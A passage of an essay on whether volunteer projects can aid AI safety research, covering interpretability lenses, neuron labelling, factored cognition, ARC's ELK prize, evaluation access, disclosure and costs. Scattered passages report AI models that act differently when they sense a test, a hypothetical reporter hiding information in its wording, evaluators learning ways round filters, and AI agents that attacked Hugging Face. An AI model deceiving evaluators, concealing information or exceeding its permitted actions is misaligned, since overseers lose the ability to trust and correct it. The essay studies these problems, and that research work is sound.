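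It improves on an earlier method, the J-lens. Both use Jacobians, which are tables showing how much each number later in the model changes when a number earlier in it changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in a text:

J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) ÷ n

Some positions give very noisy tables, which spoil the average. The J++ lens sorts the model's internal states into clusters, calculates one table, C, for each cluster, and combines them using learned weights:

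J = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …

In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the new lens revealed intermediate steps more reliably than two earlier lenses. They asked readers to treat this as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. They also released their code, the finished lenses and an online demonstration.

Suppose a few volunteers wanted to check this on Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model in the demonstration. Its 27 billion parameters take about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on one large graphics processor, though the calculations need extra memory. The hours below are assumptions.

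| Task | Volunteer hours | Processor hours | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the code and load the released lenses | 6 | 2 | Results match the demonstration on ten prompts |
| Rerun the published comparison | 10 | 10 | Scores are close to the published ones |
| Write 200 new two-step questions | 20 | 2 | A second person confirms each hidden step |
| Try the three lenses on the new questions | 6 | 6 | A script looks for the hidden step in each lens's top ten words |
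| Recalculate the lenses from different text | 15 | 60 | The new lenses get similar scores |
| Repeat the test on an untrained copy of the model | 5 | 10 | The lenses find almost nothing |
| Write up the results and publish the code | 15 | 0 | An outsider can run it from the instructions |
| Total | 77 | 90 | |

At $3 an hour, the processor would cost $270. The larger demand is on the volunteers' time, and most of the work can't be divided among many people. Twenty people could write ten questions each, but the other tasks mostly have to happen in order and suit one or two people who know the code. A large group would do better to split into small teams, each working on a different paper.

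The checks also work better when the original result holds up, because matching scores mean the volunteers probably ran the code correctly. If the scores differ, someone has to find out whether the original claim was wrong or the volunteers made a mistake, which may take hours of help from an expert or the original researchers. An organiser should allow time for this before recruiting anyone.

### Labelling the parts of a model

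A language model contains many neurons, each of which produces a number for each word the model reads. A neuron "fires" strongly when its number is large. Sparse autoencoders look for patterns called features, which are combinations of these numbers. To label a neuron or a feature, someone reads the passages where it fires most strongly and works out what they have in common. If the passages mention Denver, Boulder and the Rocky Mountains, the label might be "Colorado".

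In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire gave this job to AI agents. The agents labeled neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the researchers tested the labels in several ways.

In one test, another AI model used a label to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. The label "American states" would be too broad for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, but it might still score well because random passages rarely mention any state. Volunteers could make the test harder by adding passages about other states, such as Utah.

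Another test used the label to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each word. The researchers disabled the neuron, put the predictions in its place, and measured how much of the damage to the model's performance this repaired:

score = damage repaired by the predictions ÷ most damage that could be repaired

The score was 73% for strong firings, so if disabling a neuron did 100 units of damage, of which at most 80 could be repaired, the predictions would repair about 58. In a third test, an AI model used the labels to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

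Scores like these could turn labelling into a game like Foldit, but people would be slow at work that agents already do. If three people each spent ten minutes on every feature, a million features would take 500,000 hours. Volunteers would probably be more useful looking for labels that score well but are wrong.

Projects that ask volunteers to label a model's features would also need a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found apparent responses to human emotions because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons it made. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise give plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. A labelling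 project could mix in features from an untrained network without telling volunteers which they were. If volunteers labelled those just as confidently, the project's labels would be weak evidence of what the trained model had learned.

### Why correct labels may not explain the model

Even a complete set of correct labels would not explain how the features work together. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might interact. Many interactions involve more than two features or happen only in certain contexts.

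Reading the connections directly from the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part affects another, would help researchers. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why this is difficult in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A model must pass information about a huge number of features through a channel too narrow to keep them all separate. Two features that never appear together can therefore have a strong connection that looks important but does nothing useful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens. Turner, Wu and Batson studied the problem in a one-layer model because nobody had yet been able to point to specific examples in a trained transformer.

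The main long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model had proved difficult, but two other reasons were more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. The company also needs to investigate incidents in which its models have already done something wrong.

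This weakens the case for a huge volunteer project to label everything in the hope that an explanation will emerge. The new priorities are also harder for volunteers to help with, because monitoring and investigating Claude require access to its internals. Labels may still be useful, since the team still studies what happens inside models.

One of the newer methods, the natural language autoencoder, could still give volunteers a manageable task. It uses two copies of a language model. The first turns a model's internal state into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the state from that description. The two train together until the reconstruction is close. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases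 where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test, but its output didn't mention this. They also released autoencoders for popular open models.

Volunteers can read these descriptions without learning to interpret a sparse autoencoder, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A volunteer could check this by writing a conversation in which a single detail suggests that the user is a nurse, then removing the detail to see whether "nurse" disappears from the description. Each test would take a few minutes and, like Space Warps' simulated lenses, have a known answer. A collection of such tests would help people judge how far to trust the method, even if no one explains the whole model.

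### Splitting an argument among strangers

Factored cognition is an attempt to divide reasoning into parts, as labelling does with a model. It involves splitting a hard question into pieces small enough for people to answer while each seeing only one. If it worked, people might be able to check an AI system's long argument without any one person understanding all of it.

Ought (2020), a non-profit research group, used film reviews to test whether people can evaluate an argument one step at a time. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then used smaller claims and short quotations to build an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid, without reading the review or the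 other steps. An argument passed only if every step passed.

The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, each of which came in three versions. When judges saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance. With the most detailed version and the best settings, the results were:

| | Method accepted the claim | Method rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim was true | 10 | 14 |
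| Claim was false | 1 | 24 |

The method accepted only one false claim, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. The researchers chose the settings for this result after seeing the data. With another reasonable choice of settings, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

Some of the mistakes came from dividing the argument. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", but meant this as an insult to immature adults. The evidence of their real age was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could convey it. Judges also often failed to notice when a step left out necessary evidence. Extra judges would do little to correct that, just as extra votes did little for Galaxy Zoo's blurred images.

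Long arguments make the problem worse. If judges correctly accept each valid step 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a valid argument will pass 66% of the time if it has four steps, 35% if it has ten and 12% if it has 20. Organisers can relax the standard for each step, but then more bad arguments will pass.

In a related experiment, programmers took turns on maths problems. Each had ten minutes and the notes from the people before them. Someone could write a fast test for prime numbers in one turn without understanding the whole problem. But other problems seemed to need more than ten minutes of continuous thought, and people spent some of their turns tidying the notes.

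Ought later tried to collect examples of alignment research tasks, so that people could see which ones AI systems might do. Its 2022 *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* offered $200 to $2,000 for each task with 2 to 20 worked examples. One contributor proposed the task of listing the background concepts a reader needs for a paper, and split it into three steps. While writing the examples, the contributor found that the right list for a concept depended on the paper it came from, so the steps were harder to separate than they had seemed.

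These small early experiments don't show that factored cognition can't work, and film reviews are an odd test of it because their meaning often depends on tone. A reader of Evans's forum post about the research later asked what had happened to it and what this implied for similar schemes.

### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, invited the public to work on a theoretical problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In its standard example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and make the camera show a picture of the diamond still in place. The system might have information that the diamond was gone, and the problem is how to train it to report that information.

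ARC imagines training a "reporter" to answer questions using the system's internal state. An honest reporter would describe the information in that state, while a bad one would say what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so ordinary training can't distinguish between them.

The rules in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* made the problem more suitable for a crowd because entrants could win without solving it. They could earn $5,000 for a training method that handled every counterexample ARC had published. The top prize was $50,000, for a promising idea that ARC hadn't considered.

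Many people proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers helped a second AI system, hoping that honest answers would contain the most useful information. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Entrants replied that training could restrict the wording and require the answers to be consistent. ARC then pointed out that a reporter could still hide information in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Proposals that forced ARC to resort to this counterexample won prizes.

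Sam Marks suggested instead that training could penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In a series of thefts, the thief might put a false picture in front of the camera faster each time, until the switch happens between two frames. A bad reporter would suddenly change its answer at that point, although almost nothing in the world had changed. ARC's counterexample was a system that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answers suddenly.

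The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Of the 29 entries it credited by name, 16 were versions of the idea about helping a second AI system.

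Contest entrants therefore worked separately on the whole problem instead of dividing it into parts, and they repeated each other's work a lot. ARC couldn't prevent this by having people claim tasks, as the Equational Theories Project did, because nobody knew in advance what the tasks were. ARC did post some counterexamples during the contest so that later entrants could avoid the same mistakes.

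Judging the 197 proposals also required ARC's own researchers. Reviewing each one for an hour would have taken about five weeks of work in total. ARC admitted making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

ARC also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and the contest may have done better at this. Marks later co-authored the work on natural language autoencoders. He might have entered the field anyway, and several other winners were already established researchers. ARC later turned to the more formal open problem of making precise the assumption that two things are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

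### AI Safety Ideas

In 2022 Apart Research opened AI Safety Ideas, a website meant to make it easier to find a problem to work on. People could post research ideas, browse other people's and find collaborators. The founders wanted something between an introductory course and three months of full-time study, for people who couldn't travel or leave their jobs. They planned to let users turn ideas into hypotheses, attach positive and negative results, and offer bounties for answers.

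They listed a lack of users among the main risks. Apart then focused on hackathons, which provide a deadline, teammates and judges as well as a question. Anyone can post an idea on the website in a few minutes, but someone with experience has to turn it into a task that a newcomer can finish, then check the result. A longer list of ideas creates more of this work. The hackathons partly fill this gap in the website's plan.

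### Does the hard part divide?

Some researchers think the central difficulty in alignment is finding the right way to state the problem. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) describes a change of mind about circuits, the groups of components inside a model that carry out a task together. CarolusRenniusVitellius had treated the exact definition of a circuit as a detail to settle later, but came to believe it was the real source of confusion. If so, asking a thousand volunteers to catalogue circuits would be premature, because each would have to decide what counted as one and their catalogues wouldn't fit together.

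The opposite view is that researchers discover the right concepts by running many experiments. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that much of the field gave up on individual neurons too early because it misread some famous examples. He now thinks most neurons are understandable and recommends "rapid normal science", in which people and AI agents look at a network's own parts and run many experiments. His colleagues' results support him to some extent. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside AI companies knows whether it applies to models whose designs those companies keep secret.

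Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have also moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular problems and measuring whether their methods help. Critics reply that people rarely know in advance which research will lead to a breakthrough, so demanding quick results could discourage the most important work.

Small results sometimes accumulate. After Anthropic published the J-lens, a user of the forum LessWrong posted an improvement for early layers, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey soon built it into the J++ lens. The contributors didn't have to settle what a "concept" in a model is first, but they were improving an existing method, as Polymath8's groups were before Maynard found a better one.

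*United We Align*, a research agenda inspired partly by Foldit, suggests that organisers who want to use crowds need a way to reward progress and a way to break the problem into local pieces that combine into a full solution. These requirements are sensible, but people with different views of alignment disagree about whether alignment meets them.

Even if most of the work divides, the remainder limits what volunteers can achieve. Ought's call for tasks gave the example of a field in which AI could automate 70% of the work and not the other 30%. The same arithmetic applies to a crowd. If volunteers finished their 70% instantly, the whole project would still take 30% as long as before:

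greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3 times

That would help enormously, but adding more volunteers would not help further. Nobody knows the real percentages, and published research may make the share of work that can be divided look larger than it is. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says that it mostly covers problems already clear enough to write a paper about.

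One practical response to this uncertainty is to choose tasks whose results would still be useful if the current theory turned out to be wrong. Researchers first studied neurons, then moved to the features found by sparse autoencoders, and Goodfire now argues for neurons again. If Goodfire is right, millions of labels for autoencoder features would lose much of their value. A careful record of what a particular open-weight model did, with the prompt, settings and code, would remain useful because any later theory would have to explain that behavior.

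## Where the comparison with AI safety breaks down

Some judgements of harm have no agreed right answer, and the central problems in alignment may not divide into parts. AI safety research also differs from the older volunteer projects in seven other ways, and organisers can do much more about some of these than others.

### Findings that expire

AI models can become unavailable within weeks, whereas the bound that Polymath8 proved in 2014 is still correct and a spiral galaxy will look the same for millions of years. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study of 15 named models, measured between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of them were no longer available. The researchers still had the raw outputs, but nobody could run the same tests again.

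Companies often give more warning than that. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would shut down gpt-image-1-mini, an image model, on 1 December. But a team that spends three months on a project and several more writing it up could still finish after the shutdown. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) points to the same problem in medicine, where a company can retire a model before a paper about it comes out.

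Even if an old model is still running, most people may have moved on to a newer one. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 publications and found that the newest model named in each was typically about nine months old at publication. The 40 were not a random sample, so this figure may not hold for the whole field.

A finding about an old model can still be true. The same paper argues that a 500-day-old study may remain the best evidence about a past experiment, while a 20-day-old benchmark can already mislead if its conclusion is about "AI" in general. For example, the claim that a particular model changed its answer in 30 of 100 conversations in June 2026 will stay true, but the general claim that chatbots give in to users might become outdated.

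Volunteers can also avoid losing access to a model by keeping a copy of an open-weight one. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, recommends this, and *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) gives psychologists similar advice.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each conclusion in a professional audit of an AI company should come with the conditions under which it holds, and should lapse automatically when they change. Volunteers could do the same, and rerun their tests on each new model to keep their findings current. But unlike Galaxy Zoo's astronomers, who could finish a catalogue, they would never be done, because a catalogue of model failures needs new entries after every major release.

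### A subject that can react

Observing a galaxy doesn't change it, but AI models can behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI that showed this effect.

Instead of running tests, volunteers could read records of ordinary use. Companies hold most of these records, but people can donate their own conversations, as they did for WildChat, a public dataset of chats with ChatGPT. The difference between tests and ordinary use matters little when checking whether a model gives the right dose of a drug, but it matters a great deal when checking whether the model would deceive its developers, because such behaviour may be rare in donated chats and the model might detect any test for it.

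### Access to the strongest models

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers could look up the same spectra as the astronomers, and anyone can download the Linux kernel. AI companies, however, keep the internals of their strongest models private, along with most records of how they trained them. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments use only public information and products. Those sources rarely show the exact conditions of a company's own tests or whether it withheld bad results.

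*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, people can send the model prompts and read its output. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to train the model further.

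Anyone using a public chatbot has black-box access at best. The product's filters can hide what the model is able to do, and its usage limits can leave researchers with too few results for reliable statistics. Even professional evaluators have often had little time. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In late 2026 two companies gave a few outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the team's six members had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research,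 Goodfire and the non-profit research lab Transluce.

The terms of access vary. Transluce describes a six-week project in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, under conditions that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Who | What they can examine | Limits on what they publish |
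|---|---|---|
| Volunteer with a public chatbot | Prompts and replies | Few, apart from the terms of use |
| Volunteer with an open-weight model | Everything inside the model, but seldom its training data | Few |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, and information from staff | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models at several stages of training, with training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm anything learned only from staff |
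| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Critics told NPR that OpenAI had promised more than this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such arrangements, that it expected to deepen them, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people.

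Volunteers can't join these programmes, since the companies choose whom to admit. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team. But volunteers can get full access to open-weight models, which are not far behind the leading models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the Chinese company DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind them. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so outsiders can study how training produced a particular behaviour.

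Open-weight models are a good substitute for studying language models in general, but they can't show whether OpenAI's own training encourages a model to undermine its safeguards, which Apollo Research is investigating among other questions.

### What an experiment costs

A Zooniverse classification costs the volunteer almost nothing. If it takes a minute on a 50-watt computer, the electricity costs about $0.00017 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

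Testing an AI agent is much more expensive. Suppose an evaluation has 200 tasks, and in each one the model reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000. At assumed prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, one run costs:

200 × (0.5 × $5 + 0.02 × $25) = $600

One run would cost $600, which would pay for the electricity for about 3.6 million Zooniverse classifications. Five runs, to see how much the results vary by chance, would cost $3,000. At the same prices, a simpler test of 1,000 questions, each with 300 input tokens and 300 output tokens, would cost $9.

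Projects can avoid most of this cost if one team pays for the run and publishes the records for volunteers to read for free. If ten people read each of the 200 records, the computing cost is 30 cents per reading.

Companies may also offer to pay, but a project that accepts would depend on the company it is examining. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. A volunteer project with a similar arrangement would need a second source of money in case the company withdrew its support over an unwelcome finding.

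### Findings that help attackers

Nobody can do much harm with the shape of a galaxy or a bound on the gaps between primes, but someone could with a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. Deeper access to a model can also make findings more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can retrain a model and study its filters would learn ways around those filters, and that this knowledge could help attackers if it leaked.

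Computer security researchers have long dealt with this through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to the supplier, waits for a fix, then publishes the details so that others can learn from them. A deadline keeps the supplier from ignoring the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. If the supplier fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix.

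An AI safety project can easily copy the open-source practice of reporting a flaw privately and setting a deadline for publishing it, but it can't count on a fix. Once OpenSSL's developers had fixed Heartbleed, updated servers were safe from it. A company can train a model to refuse a particular prompt, but a reworded version may still work after the deadline has passed. The same attack may also work on several companies' models, so the finder has to warn all of them. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If an attack produced instructions for making a toxin, they would still be dangerous to publish after the model was fixed.

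Volunteers also need legal protection, because they have no employer's lawyers to defend them if testing a model's safeguards breaks the company's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", which would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practices.

Most volunteer findings would not help an attacker. Repeating a published experiment or measuring how often a model flatters people is usually harmless. A project can identify the dangerous tests in advance and publish their failure rates without the prompts that caused the failures. The public can't check those results, so a second team should repeat the tests privately. The dangerous tests will suit a few trusted people better than an open crowd.

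### When a wrong answer reassures people

If 3% of the labels in a galaxy catalogue are wrong, astronomers can estimate the error and allow for it. But wrongly concluding that an AI system is safe may lead a company to release it or people to trust it.

Suppose volunteers have 3,000 conversations with a model and see no dangerous failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is:

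(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If volunteers have 3,000 conversations with a model and see no failures, they still can't confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly one in 1,000, because a model with a rate of one in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of producing the same result. At that rate, a model with ten million conversations a day would fail about 10,000 times a day. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, volunteers would need about three million conversations without a failure. Even that would only be informative if their conversations resembled ordinary use.

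The contrast is weaker with Linux, where mistakes can also do serious harm. Kernel developers keep fixing the system after its release, and they don't treat the absence of reported bugs as proof that there are none. Volunteers in AI safety can do the same. A failure that one person finds is real even if 100 others missed it. When volunteers find no failures, their report should include how many attempts they made and which methods they used.

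Professional auditors can't promise much more yet. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even if volunteers word their reports carefully, a company can still advertise that hundreds of people tested its model and found nothing wrong.

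### Who can act on a finding

If a Linux maintainer rejects a fix, the contributor can legally release their own version of the kernel that includes it. Someone who finds a fault in a company's model can only report it.

Outsiders with much more power than volunteers have had trouble getting the evidence they want. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

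Liam Byrne MP, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, refused in a letter of 4 December 2026 because the missing information could help other developers advance faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Three months earlier, Ruberry (2026) had reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute.

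Public pressure does have some effect. NPR reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face and alarmed the field. METR's report on Anthropic prompted calls for new regulation, even though most of the key evidence had been removed. Volunteers can add to this pressure by publishing findings that journalists, customers and regulators can check.

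Volunteers could also ask a company to agree in advance to answer every serious report by a fixed date, and then publish a list of unanswered reports. But the company would have to accept these terms, and it could answer a report without fixing the problem. Project design can do little to change this.

### Unpaid work for rich companies

Red-teaming contests have drawn complaints about cheap labour, and research that offers no prizes could draw a similar objection. *Dark citizen science* (Riley and Mason-Wilkes, 2024) compares Galaxy Zoo with reCAPTCHA, a test that websites use to distinguish people from programs.

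An early version of reCAPTCHA showed two distorted words. The software already had the answer to one, so that word worked like a gold-standard item. The other came from a scanned text that software could not read, so people who passed the test also transcribed a word. Google bought the system in 2009. A later version asks people to pick out pictures of objects such as street signs, and Google says on its website that labels like these can help train AI.

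Galaxy Zoo and reCAPTCHA both have unpaid people sort images and produce useful data. But Galaxy Zoo's volunteers know the purpose of their work, choose to do it and can stop whenever they like. Most people who complete a reCAPTCHA don't know they are producing data, and they can't easily avoid it if they want to use the website. Riley and Mason-Wilkes also question how far the public benefits, since much of the value goes to Google. In 2016 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over reCAPTCHA's unpaid transcription, partly because typing one word takes a few seconds and users received free services such as Gmail.

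Riley and Mason-Wilkes also criticise Galaxy Zoo, whose blog once measured volunteers' output in "Kevin-weeks", the number of galaxies that a PhD student called Kevin could classify in a week. They see this as a sign that volunteers were replacing paid researchers. Volunteers' classifications then trained Zoobot, which can replace the volunteers. Both authors had insecure research jobs and acknowledged their personal stake in the question. Their worry about jobs is less convincing for Galaxy Zoo, which had far more images than its astronomers could sort.

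An AI safety project can easily tell volunteers what their work is for and let them quit. Ensuring that the public benefits is harder, because a company could use the findings mainly to improve a product. Before people join, organisers should tell them which companies will receive the data, whether those companies may train models on it, and what the project will publish.

Unpaid research also excludes people who can't afford it. A three-month SPAR project takes about 65 to 260 hours, so someone who could otherwise earn $15 an hour would give up $975 to $3,900. People with children, second jobs or no savings are less likely to manage this, and they may then lack the experience that employers in the field look for. Their absence also hurts the research, because people often notice failures that relate to their own lives.

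Many volunteers would reject the idea that anyone is exploiting them. When Jordan Raddick and colleagues surveyed nearly 11,000 Galaxy Zoo volunteers, the most common main motive was a wish to contribute to scientific research. This is a good reply to the charge that volunteers are tricked, but it doesn't answer the objection about exclusion, because the survey could not include people who never had the time to join. Stipends would help those people, but paying 100 people $3,900 each would cost $390,000.

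### Which differences a project can remove

The table ranks the seven differences by how much project design can do to remove them, from most to least. The order is a judgement and would differ between projects.

| Difference | Most useful step | Whose help the project needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computing cost | Pay for one run and share the records | A funder |
| 2. Findings that expire | Keep copies of open-weight models and rerun tests on new ones | People willing to maintain the tests |
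| 3. Findings that help attackers | Decide before testing what to publish | Every company whose model is affected |
| 4. Cost of error | Report the number of attempts as well as the failures | Anyone who quotes the results |
| 5. Access | Study open-weight models | The company, if the question is about its own model |
| 6. A subject that can react | Compare tests with records of ordinary use | Users or companies that hold the records |
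| 7. Power | Make findings easy for others to check | The company, or a government that can compel it |

Lack of access is an easier problem to solve than a model that reacts to being tested. An open-weight model gives volunteers access to everything inside it, but they may still be unable to tell whether it would behave the same way outside a test.
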